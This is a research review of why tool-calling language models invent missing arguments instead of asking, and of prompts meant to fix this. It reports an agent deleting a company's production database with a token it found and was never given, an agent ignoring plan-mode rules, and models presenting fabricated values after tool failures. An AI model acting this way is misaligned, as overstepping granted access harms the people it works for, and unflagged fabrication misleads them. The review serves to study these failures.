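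Yin and colleagues also tried to fix the model that hallucinated in 90.2% of cases with no tool. An instruction not to use tools outside the list lowered the rate only to 87.5%. Preference training that ranked honest admissions above made-up tools lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on the original task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Training examples and empty slots

Fine-tuning data may also teach models to call tools by default. Ross and colleagues suspect that datasets have this effect when a suitable tool is nearly always available.

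The call format can add to the problem, because it presents the model with named slots. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of how twelve models use live web services, demonstrates this on a small scale with a task that needed three parameters. When the models received the service's full schema of twenty parameters, they filled in 5.4 on average and 17 in the most extreme case. They could not have known some of these values, such as the marker that tells a service which page of results to send next. When they received a schema with only the three relevant parameters, the average fell to 3.0.

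The second figure is less informative than it looks, because the models had only three slots and could hardly have filled more. The first figure matters more because it shows that some models fill slots when the task gives them no reason to. The researchers made the change to remove a nuisance from a different experiment, and did not examine whether the models would have asked a question instead.

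Models may also ask less when they have to act than when they only give an opinion. *DelegationBench* (2026), which concerns when an agent needs the user's permission, had models judge a proposed action in each scenario and also carry out the same scenario as a task with tools. Every task included an action designed for asking. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%.

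The call format was only part of the cause of this drop. The tasks also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the models had less reason to ask.

### Swapping the pre-trained models

Researchers can find out which stage of training causes a behavior by combining different pre-trained models with different fine-tuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to judge a treatment differently when its description mentions survival instead of death. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination.

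Each resulting model had 32 bias scores. If instruction data caused the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar scores, and if pre-training caused them, models built from the same pre-trained model should have similar scores, whatever data came later. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and well separated. Grouping by pre-trained model gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral from other developers showed the same pattern.

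Pre-training therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is a low score, and the groups overlapped a good deal. When the researchers compared individual test scenarios instead of averages, the scores were 0.066 for pre-training and 0.034 for instruction data, both statistically significant. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the effect can't be attributed to the pre-training text alone.

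Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on a test of whether people accept an argument because they believe its conclusion. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The bias appeared only after fine-tuning, which complicates calling pre-training its origin. But when the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most of the models kept the direction of bias associated with their pre-training. Invented values could arise in a similar way, with pre-training supplying a tendency that shows only once a model learns to call tools.

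The result may not transfer, because the experiment involved no tool calls or reinforcement learning, and neither dataset was meant to change the biases. By contrast, Shi and colleagues aimed their data at the behavior in question, and a 10% change moved refusal rates by more than 70 points in three of four models. A tendency that begins in pre-training can still be easy to change with later training.

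### Whether the model detects the gap

A model that guesses may not have detected that information is missing, or it may have detected this and guessed anyway. Interpretability research, which studies the activity inside a model, offers some evidence on which happens.

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles factual questions. They found that the model says it doesn't know by default, and that internal features that respond to familiar people and things switch this default off. The researchers suggest that hallucinations often occur when these features switch it off by mistake, for instance because a name is familiar but the relevant fact is not.

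In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues linked a similar mechanism to pre-training. They found patterns of activity in a pre-trained model that mark an entity as known or unknown, then altered those patterns in the chat model built from it. This could make the chat model refuse questions about known entities, or make up details about entities it would otherwise have refused to discuss. Pre-training had evidently produced a signal for missing knowledge, and fine-tuning had connected that signal to refusals. This is evidence against the view that pre-training leaves a model able only to fill gaps.

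Both studies concern a model's recall of facts about the world, whereas an invented argument involves information missing from the request. The forum post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* is closer to that case. It reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has separate representations of whether a question is answerable and whether the model is going to abstain.

In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to detect errors in tool calls. Just before the model wrote each argument, a probe predicted whether the value would be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect value, it ranked the correct one higher 98.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the probability the model assigned to its own tokens, a common measure of confidence. Because the prediction comes before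 the value, software could act on it before the model finishes writing the call.

The instruction or earlier results contained the correct values in these tasks, so the probe detected mistakes rather than missing information. It worked well only for the dataset and model it was trained on. Part of its success may come from recognizing which parameters are difficult, since the activity before a value also reflects which slot comes next.

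In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read a model's internal activity at the end of a finished call, using 18 models. In most models that called tools reliably, the probes ranked a faulty call above a sound one more than 80% of the time, and they did better on larger models. Probes trained on some kinds of error also recognized others, often more than 75% of the time, which suggests a general signal that something is wrong. The "missing parameter" error category covers calls in which the model left out a required argument, not requests in which the user did.

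*What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. A signal that an outside classifier can read may have no effect on what the model writes.

Written reasoning gives more direct evidence that models sometimes notice missing information and answer anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with missing premises and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned the problem. Reinforcement learning on such questions raised the share that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking declined to answer from 21.1% to 63.6%, but the trained model's reasoning noted the missing information in 77.8% of cases. So in at least 14% of cases, the model wrote that something was missing and still answered.

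Gu and colleagues then trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not. After this training, models that detected a gap almost always abstained. The order probably matters for tool calls too, because a model's chance to ask comes before it starts writing the call.

Models may also be worse at asking for missing information than at detecting that it is missing. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), reasoning models asked for missing premises in only about half of cases, even when the prompt explicitly encouraged them to. The questions they did ask were accurate, and the researchers suspect that the models could detect the gaps but lacked the ability to ask about them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) describes the same pattern in models that work with images, including OpenAI's o3. But accurate questions show only that the models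 detected the gaps they asked about, and they may have missed the others.

Changing the model's internal activity can test this better than counting its questions. *RealControlBench* (2026) added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Qwen3-8B without changing its weights. In one example, the model needed a stock symbol that the user had not given. With the added pattern, it asked for the symbol instead of making a call, and once the user supplied "TSLA" it made the call with that value. The model could evidently ask a suitable question, although it needed the added pattern to do so. A single example does not show how often the method works, or whether the model would also ask about requests that are already complete.

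### How to separate the causes

These causes can all operate at once, and they affect different parts of the process. Pre-training shapes which value looks plausible. Fine-tuning data and rewards mainly affect whether the model opens a call, and a strict schema affects what it can write once the call is open. An experiment on missing arguments would have to vary each of them while keeping the others fixed:

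| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The pre-trained model, with identical later training | Models from the same pre-training invent values at similar rates, whatever data they are tuned on |
| Fine-tuning data | The share of examples in which a value is missing and the reply asks for it | The rate falls as that share rises, in every pre-trained model |
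| Rewards for finishing | Whether a justified question earns credit in reinforcement learning | The rate rises during training only if questions earn nothing |
| Training to reason | Whether the model reasons before acting, compared at equal task reward | The version that reasons invents more values even when it is no better at the task |
| Call format | Whether the schema allows "not given", in the same finished model | The rate changes with no further training |

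The test requests should come in pairs, one complete and one with a required value removed, so that a model can't do well by asking every time. The researchers would also need to count invented values directly, because measuring only task success can miss guesses that happen to be right.

Even a reduced version would be expensive. Two pre-trained models, two fine-tuning datasets and two reward schemes give eight combinations, or 24 training runs with three random seeds each. No published study appears to have done this for missing arguments. Experiments that teach a model to ask usually start from one model and change one stage of its training. If the model then asks more often, the change works as a remedy, but it could work whether the guessing began in pre-training or later.

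## A prompt that makes models ask: the NoisyToolBench experiment

Anyone who builds a harness can rewrite its prompt without the data and computing power needed to retrain a model. In *Learning to Ask*, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested how much a prompt alone can do. They built NoisyToolBench, a set of faulty requests for tools, and wrote a prompt called Ask-when-Needed. They tested the prompt on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, all released by early 2025, so the results describe an older generation of models.

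### What people leave out

To find out how requests go wrong, Wang and colleagues took 100 tools from ToolBench, a collection of web services. Ten volunteers with bachelor's degrees and experience with language models each wrote one request for every tool, for a total of 1,000 requests. The researchers then picked out the faulty ones by hand.

Of the faulty requests, 56.0% lacked key information, like the request for an alarm with no time. Another 17.3% contained an error, such as a mistyped password, and 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do. The remaining 11.3% mentioned something ambiguous, such as "The Matrix", a title that more than one film might share.

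The paper does not give the number of faulty requests. The percentages match 84, 26, 23 and 17 out of 150, although larger totals also fit. If 150 requests were faulty, about one request in twelve lacked key information. Ordinary users may leave out more than the volunteers, who knew which tool each request was for.

Wang and colleagues built the test from 200 clear ToolBench requests rather than from the volunteers' requests. They altered each of the 200 to introduce a fault, then wrote down the question a model should ask, the user's answer, and the calls that should follow. The reported rates are all multiples of 2%, which implies 50 requests for each of the four faults.

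### The Ask-when-Needed prompt

The main comparison used a chain-of-thought set-up, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Ask-when-Needed adds a check before each call:

1. The model receives the user's request together with the documentation for the available tools.
2. It compares the two, to see whether the request supplies every argument the tools need and whether the details look correct.
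3. If something is missing or looks wrong, it asks the user about it.
4. If none of the tools can do what the user wants, it says so in a fixed sentence.
5. It makes no call until it has all the information it needs. If nothing is missing, it skips the question and makes the call.

With the alarm tool, the model would identify that the schema requires "time" and the request doesn't include it. It would ask what time the user wants to get up and write the call only after receiving "06:15".

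The prompt has the model check the request before it starts a tool call, while a question is still a natural way to continue. It also calls this check the model's "main responsibility", so that asking becomes part of the job, and includes worked examples of the different faults. Wang and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so we don't know whether the instruction, the extra step or the examples had the most effect.

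### More questions, but not always more success

The table shows the results for requests with missing information, first without the prompt and then with it. The last column gives the average number of redundant questions per request with the prompt.

| Model | Asked the right question | Made the correct calls | Gave the right final answer | Redundant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74% → 74% | 36% → 44% | 22% → 24% | 0.66 |
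| GPT-4 | 74% → 94% | 48% → 62% | 32% → 50% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% | 34% → 36% | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% → 70% | 40% → 52% | 20% → 36% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22% → 86% | 18% → 40% | 10% → 18% | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% → 54% | 26% → 50% | 20% → 50% | 0.18 |
| o3-mini | 0% → 78% | 16% → 54% | 16% → 52% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% → 80% | 22% → 52% | 16% → 34% | 0.16 |

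With the prompt, seven of the eight models asked the right question much more often. The largest change was in o3-mini, a reasoning model. Without the prompt, it never asked the right question but still made the correct calls for 8 of the 50 requests, so p, the chance that a guess is right, was about 0.16 for this model and these requests. Wang and colleagues credit its reasoning for the correct calls, though some may have been lucky guesses. With the prompt, o3-mini gave the right final answer to 26 requests instead of 8.

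GPT-4o gained far less from its questions. It asked the right question for 45 requests, up from 26, and made the correct calls for 29, up from 24, but it gave the right final answer for only 18, up from 17. After the user replies, a model still has to put the value into the right parameter and read the tool's result correctly, and GPT-4o often failed at these steps.

How much asking helps depends on the rest of the harness. Wang and colleagues also tested the prompt in a set-up where a model can abandon an unsuccessful line of calls and try another. There, the prompt raised GPT-4o's final success from 18% to 46%, and GPT-3.5's from 12% to 46%.

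A model got credit for asking the right question even if it had already made a wrong call. That order matters little when the call fetches a weather forecast, but a question asked after a wrong payment is too late to prevent it.

### Limits of the test

A program played the user. If the model's question was similar enough in meaning to the expected one, the program gave the prepared answer. Otherwise it replied that it could not provide additional information. GPT-4o then graded the calls and the final answers. When people checked 50 cases, the automatic scores agreed with theirs 90% of the time. GPT-4o's gain of one request in final success is therefore too small to distinguish from scoring error, but o3-mini's rise from 0% to 78% in asking is far too large to be a scoring mistake.

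GPT-4o asked about three redundant questions for every five requests, but Wang and colleagues give no figures without the prompt, so we can't tell how many of these it added. Some may also have been sensible questions that the researchers had not anticipated. In the set-up that allows several lines of calls, Gemini 1.5 Flash asked 5.34 redundant questions per request with missing information and 9.08 per request with several possible meanings, which is more than users would be likely to tolerate.

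Every request in the main test was faulty, so a model could do well by asking every time. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the prompt on 200 clear requests from ToolBench. The success rate fell from 54% to 51% for GPT-4o, stayed at 64% for DeepSeek-V3, and rose by four points for Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. On 200 clear requests from another collection, ShortcutsBench, GPT-4o's rate of correct calls fell from 45.0% to 42.5%, and no other model got worse.

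Wang and colleagues conclude that the prompt does no harm on clear requests. That is reasonable for accuracy, since the drops for GPT-4o amount to only five or six requests in 200. But neither test measured how often models asked questions about requests that were already complete, so a model could have asked one every time, received an answer, and lost no accuracy.

### Suppressing a tendency without removing it

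Wang and colleagues attribute guessing to the training objective, next-token prediction, but they greatly reduce guessing with a prompt. The prompt changes neither the objective nor the model's weights. If the objective alone forced models to guess, no prompt could have made o3-mini ask. Next-token prediction therefore can't be a sufficient explanation, although pre-training may still contribute to guessing, along with the later causes.

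The two positions are compatible if we treat asking as a prediction that depends on the context. A model is likely to make a call when the prompt contains only a request and a list of tools, but it becomes more likely to ask a question when the prompt also includes an instruction to check for missing information and examples of assistants doing so.

The size of the change is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of asking divided by the probability of not asking. Suppose for simplicity that the model either asks or makes a call. If the odds of asking start at o and an instruction multiplies them by k, the new probability is

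P(ask) = k × o / (1 + k × o)

If a model has a 1% chance of asking, its odds of asking are 1 to 99. An instruction that multiplies those odds by 50 makes them 50 to 99, or a 34% chance. One that multiplies them by 1,000 makes them 1,000 to 99, or 91%. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the odds between two tokens depend on the difference between their scores. Multiplying the odds by 50 adds about 3.9 to that difference, and multiplying them by 1,000 adds about 6.9. A modest shift in scores can therefore turn a model that almost never asks into one that usually does.

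By the same rough calculation, Ask-when-Needed multiplied the odds of asking the right question by about 36 for DeepSeek-R1, 8 for GPT-4o and 4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and left them about the same for GPT-3.5. These figures are averages over whole conversations and many requests, so they don't measure the shift at any single token.

A prompt can suppress a model's tendency to guess while the prompt is in the context, but if a developer deletes it, the model goes back to guessing as often as before. To remove the tendency, training would have to change the weights so that the model asks without being reminded.

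Other text in the context can also weaken the effect. If a prompt multiplies the odds of asking by 1,000 and a later request for a short reply divides them by 20, the probability falls from 91% to 34%. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support their users' control, found a similar effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% on asking clarifying questions, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the query, including a word limit. Other models were less sensitive.

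Suppressing guesses with a prompt also leaves some risk at each missing argument. If an agent has a 91% chance of asking about each of ten missing arguments, independently of the others, it has only a 39% chance of asking about all ten. In real use, agents sometimes break written rules outright.

A prompt can work this way only if the model already has some ability to find gaps. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) offers evidence that many models do. Su and Cardie gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models simply had to answer, even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of them.

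### The cost of asking too often

Su and Cardie also found that most of the models were worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones, because they tended to call too many questions ambiguous. A prompt that tells a model to look for missing information may therefore lead it to judge complete requests incomplete.

A prompt can make a model ask more often without making it better at recognizing when information is missing. Suppose a model asks for clarification on 1% of incomplete requests and 0.1% of complete ones. An instruction that multiplies the odds of asking by 1,000 raises those rates to 91% and 50%. A better prompt would raise the odds mainly when information is missing. Ask-when-Needed may do this, since it makes the model compare the request with the documentation, but Wang and colleagues did not collect the data needed to show it.

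Prompts don't always achieve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried two on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, with questions about financial tables. A prompt to ask first made it ask about every question, clear or ambiguous. With a prompt that left the choice to the model, it asked about more of the clear questions (41.0%) than the ambiguous ones (32.9%). *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared 72 system prompts with no prompt and found that in safety decisions, too, prompts mainly shift a model's general readiness to respond in a certain way, more than its ability to tell cases apart.

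How much the extra questions matter depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose 150 of 1,000 requests are faulty and, in the same proportion as among the volunteers' faulty requests, 84 of them lack information. With the probabilities above, the model would ask about 76 of those 84 and about 425 of the 850 complete requests. At half a minute each, these 501 questions would take users a little over four hours. They would save about 46 hours if every gap were as serious as the missing alarm time, with an expected loss of 36 minutes, but less than a minute in total if every gap were as trivial as the temperature unit.

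### Prompts for asking on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Ask-when-Needed experiment on late-2026 models. Newer models may need such a prompt less, at least in conversation. In HumanAgencyBench, the average score for asking clarifying questions was 24.2%, and twelve older models scored below 10%. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%. However, those tests did not involve tools, and the low rates of asking in AM-Bench suggest that agents could still improve a lot.

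Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on a current model in *PersonaCUABench*. They took 74 web tasks, such as booking a stay or comparing products, and had a second model rewrite each request in the words of different users, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline. The rewritten requests often left things out. GPT-6 Astra then did the tasks twice, once free to choose whether to ask questions and once required to ask at least one before acting.

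The requirement raised the share of runs in which the agent asked a question from 38% to 100%, and the agent took 9.5 more steps per run. Average task completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance. With the original, complete requests for the 36 tasks that involved taking an action, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five tasks went from success to failure and one from failure to success. In those five, the simulated user answered the unnecessary question with a new constraint, such as a year for which the website had no data, and the agent followed it.

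Unlike Ask-when-Needed, the instruction Li, Cao and colleagues used demanded a question even when nothing was missing. There was also a limit to how much better questions could have helped. Across the nine models in the main experiment, only 17.1% of the runs that lost points did so purely because the user had left something out. In 59.9% of those runs, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got it wrong.

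Still, the agents mostly asked about the wrong things. Of the 609 questions the nine models asked when free to choose, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were about no requirement. Only 15% of GPT-6 Astra's questions were about an omitted requirement. A prompt that makes an agent ask more often won't help much if the questions don't address what the user left out.

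Prompts that let the model decide whether to ask have had smaller effects. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer and that it should not guess. Over 300 runs, it asked 80 more questions than it did with no note about the user, but the gain in partial progress was only 2.3 points larger. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise found that performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as models ask more questions.

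*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested two short prompts on ambiguous factual questions. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, one worked example reduced the average number of turns spent asking questions from 1.07 to 0.95 per conversation, but success fell from 71.1% to 69.3%. An explanation raised success slightly, to 71.5%. For Llama 4 Maverick, neither prompt changed success by more than half a percentage point. Both models already asked questions without these prompts, with Llama averaging 1.63 turns, so a prompt had less to correct than with o3-mini.

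Agents discover some gaps only after they have started work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop had to be. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it asked about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. It solved 91% of these tasks when it had all the information but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing.

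When Trinh and colleagues let Opus read the task and ask questions but not look at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A single check of the request at the start would miss most of these gaps. Ask-when-Needed repeats its check before every call and might catch more, but the faults in NoisyToolBench were in the request from the beginning.

Clarifying questions can also make people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who received them were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the model's response and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to leave in errors about things the model had asked about. The simulated user in NoisyToolBench never reviewed anything, so the experiment could not measure this effect.

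## When a written rule fails: the PocketOS deletion and a test of wordings

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their bookings, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the founder asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against guessing and wrote that it had guessed.

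### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

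The agent needed an access token to delete the volume and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorized volume deletions. The agent sent Railway's API a single request with the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. The request deleted the volume, which held the production data, in nine seconds.

At first the loss looked permanent. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old, and the founder spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he was in touch with the founder (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

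### Where the rule stood

The agent's explanation cites a rule never to guess, written in capital letters with an expletive, and a rule against destructive commands in git, the software that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly requests them. Crane writes that the "system rules" the agent mentioned are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and with PocketOS's own rules for the project. He later attributes the ban on destructive operations to Cursor, but he doesn't attribute the rule against guessing to either Cursor or PocketOS.

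The agent introduced the git rule with the words "On top of that, the system rules", which suggests that the rule against guessing came from somewhere else, perhaps the project rules. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* says only that both rules were "apparently" instructions the agent had received. The founder's account includes neither the session log nor the exact question he asked afterwards, so outsiders can't confirm that the rule against guessing was in the agent's context before the deletion.

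Even if it was, neither rule fitted the action well. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, and the agent compared the two only afterwards, when it called the deletion "far worse than a force push". The rule against guessing can work only if the model recognizes that it is guessing. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging shared the volume with another environment. If it did not recognize this assumption as a guess, the rule gave it no reason to stop.

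### What the agent guessed

The deletion call had every argument it needed. It contained a valid operation and the identifier of a real volume, so it would have passed a schema check. The agent guessed how much the deletion would affect. This case is more like the server maintenance tasks in UnderSpecBench, where agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a production system as when its effects would be contained.

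The agent's explanation is also weak evidence of why it acted. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question, and could have produced a plausible account from the record of its actions and the rules in its context. Live Science cautions that such apologetic language does not reflect real understanding, and Gizmodo argues that nobody should expect a chatbot to assign blame accurately. A log could confirm details such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, but not whether it had "guessed".

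We also can't estimate a failure rate from one incident. If a rule reduced the chance of an unapproved deletion to one in 100,000 sessions, a million sessions would still produce about ten. The PocketOS deletion could therefore have happened even if the rules nearly always work. If the rules were in the model's context, the incident does show that they did not make the deletion impossible.

### Permissions and a way to undo

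The founder and the hosting company disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane says that every Railway token gives full access and cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that users could create tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but that the creation process didn't make this choice obvious. PocketOS's token covered the whole account.

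Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the same delay to the API.

Under the rule for when asking is worthwhile, an undo window lowers how sure the agent must be to act without asking. Suppose a wrong deletion causes 30 hours (1,800 minutes) of disruption and a question takes half a minute. The agent should then ask unless it is more than 1 − 0.5/1,800 = 99.97% sure. If the company can reverse the deletion with 30 minutes of work, the threshold falls to 98.3%, because a wrong guess is just as likely but loses a sixtieth as much time. A token restricted to web domains would have prevented the deletion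 however sure the agent was.

A reply on Cursor's support forum makes a similar distinction between written rules and software controls. In *Cursor ignores rules and policies*, a user complained that the agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, started writing code before he had approved the plan, despite his rule requiring approval. According to the reply, such a rule is a "soft constraint" that the model can still break, and models follow rules less well in long chats. This one had run to about 263 messages. The suggested remedy was Plan Mode, in which the harness blocks file changes until the user clicks a button.

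Software controls can also have faults. Panos reported that Opus 4.6 wrote code in plan mode (*Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode*). The reply called this a known issue, and the suggested workaround was another written rule.

### Telling a model not to assume values

An example in OpenAI's guide *How to call functions with chat models* begins with the system message "Don't make assumptions about what values to plug into functions", followed by an instruction to ask for clarification if a request is ambiguous. The first sentence has been in the guide since at least June 2023, when a Japanese developer quoted it in notes titled *OpenAI APIの新機能 Function Callingの詳細解説記事*.

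In the example, a user asks what the weather is like today, and the model asks which city to check and whether the user prefers Celsius or Fahrenheit. The first question is necessary, but a model could usually choose the temperature unit itself. The instruction applies equally to every value, even when a wrong guess would do little harm.

Developers have found such instructions unreliable. In *Required parameters for function calling*, a developer posting as deepinderdeol describes telling models, including GPT-4o and several open ones, to ask for missing values. The developer put this in both the system instructions and the descriptions of functions and parameters. The models usually asked when a function had one parameter, but often filled in missing values when it had several.

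One possible reason is that a request with several parameters often supplies some of the values, so the model can start writing the call and then fill in the missing ones. When the only parameter is missing, it has nothing to put in the call. deepinderdeol also pointed out that filters would not solve the problem, because an invented value can be valid even though it should have come from the user.

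Another developer told a model to ask a follow-up question if required parameters were missing. According to the forum thread *Chat gpt function calling, requited parameters are ignored*, the model instead made a call with the user name "your_username" and the booking status "NotSet". Ordinary software could reject "your_username" as an obvious placeholder, but a check against the schema would accept "NotSet" because it is on the schema's list of allowed values.

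Forum advice often concerns tone. In *OpenAI function calling make up parameters*, one reply recommends using strict phrases such as "It is mandatory" and telling the model what to do rather than what not to do, but includes no test of either. All these reports are anecdotes, and people are more likely to post when an instruction fails than when it works, so the reports show that the failure occurs but not how often.

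Vendors don't claim that an instruction to ask will always work, either. According to Anthropic's guide to tool use, how likely Claude is to ask varies by model. No instruction can make Claude ask before a forced tool call. For OpenAI's later reasoning models, the *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* recommends working on both the developer's instructions and the function descriptions, which deepinderdeol had already tried.

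### Instructions to ask and instructions to continue

An instruction to ask can also conflict with other text in the same prompt. *How to specify arguments for 'function calling' interactively?* describes a calendar feature in development that did not ask users for missing details. The system message allowed the model to infer values, but also included instructions not to make assumptions without evidence and to ask if the request was ambiguous. A second message supplied the current date and time.

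Each of these sentences is reasonable, but together they leave the model to decide what counts as evidence. If a user asks for a meeting "tomorrow", the model can work out the day from the current date, but not the hour. It could still treat ordinary office hours as evidence and choose 10:00. A clearer instruction would allow the model to calculate a date from the current one but require it to ask for a start time.

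Other prompts discourage questions. A planning rule that a Cursor user shared in *Share your core rules for effective planning and builds* begins with "Avoid follow-up questions". When a request is ambiguous, the agent must first search the code and the web, and ask only if doubts remain. This saves the user time if the answer, such as the name of a database table, is in a file. But searching doesn't help when only the user knows the answer, and an agent told to avoid questions may settle for weak evidence. In LHAW, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far less often when told that the user was busy.

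An agent that searches for missing information may also act on what it finds. At PocketOS, the agent was looking for a way around a credential problem when it found a token that let it delete production data. There is no evidence that a prompt had told it to avoid asking questions, but the case suggests a limit for prompts that do. An agent can safely search on its own if it has read-only access, but it should have to ask before using a credential that nobody gave it for the task.

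### Giving the model an alternative to answering

The best comparison of wordings is in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), which studies a related problem. In its experiment, the model calls the right tool with suitable arguments, but the tool returns nothing usable. The model can then report the failure or answer anyway.

The researchers wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank's accounts or an airline's flights. Each asked for an exact value that only the tool could supply. The harness forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call the tool and returned the same useless result however often the model retried. In two of the eight failure types, the tool reported an error. In the other six, it reported success, but the value was missing, redacted, corrupted, cut off or out of date.

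A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the responses. It counted a response as dishonest if the response presented an unsupported value without a warning, or declined and gave a false reason, such as being unable to access account balances. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that asked for something within the tool's stated purpose.

The standard prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. With this prompt, 97 of the 688 responses (14.1%) were dishonest. The rate was 45.3% for redacted values, 23.3% for corrupted ones, and zero for the 172 responses to a reported error. The overall rate was 10.2% without the instruction and 12.1% with a more forceful version of it. Forceful wording thus made little difference here, although it was applied to an instruction to use the tool's value, not to a ban on guessing.

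Besides invented values, these figures count answers such as "Your balance is [REDACTED]" as fabrication, although the user can see that something is wrong. Redacted and corrupted values account for 59 of the 97 dishonest responses, and Sethi and colleagues don't report how many of those only repeated the faulty text.

They then tried three changes to the prompt:

| Change to the standard prompt | Dishonest responses |
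|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Add an instruction to check the result | 6.54% |
| Replace the instruction to rely on the result with one to check it | 4.51% |
| Add a required status line, OK or FAILED, before the answer | 0.87% |

The status line worked best by far, improving 92 responses and making one worse. The researchers think all three changes make the model check the result, but only the status line gives it an alternative to answering. Without a named alternative, a model that finds a fault is still instructed to supply a value.

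That explanation is plausible, but the status line differs from the other changes in more than one way. It makes the model commit to a verdict before it answers. Its instructions also list most of the failures in the benchmark, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. The experiment did not test these features separately, so the named alternative may explain only part of the effect.

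Sethi and colleagues also examined the prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks (ready-made harnesses) and found that none included instructions for handling a failed tool. Of the three prompts they tested, CrewAI's had the strongest demand for a final answer and the highest rate of dishonest responses, 24.7%, compared with 13.4% for LlamaIndex's under the same procedure. This result fits the idea that pressure to finish encourages unsupported answers, although the prompts also differ in other ways.

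The status line also helped with these frameworks' prompts, though less than in the researchers' own prompt, where it removed about 94% of dishonest responses. On the eight systems held back for testing, it reduced dishonest responses from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents', a reduction of about half.

Ordinary software can also use the status line. When the model wrote FAILED, more than 99.6% of its responses were honest reports, but it fabricated in 46% to 49% of cases when it left the line out. A harness could therefore hold back any answer without a status line.

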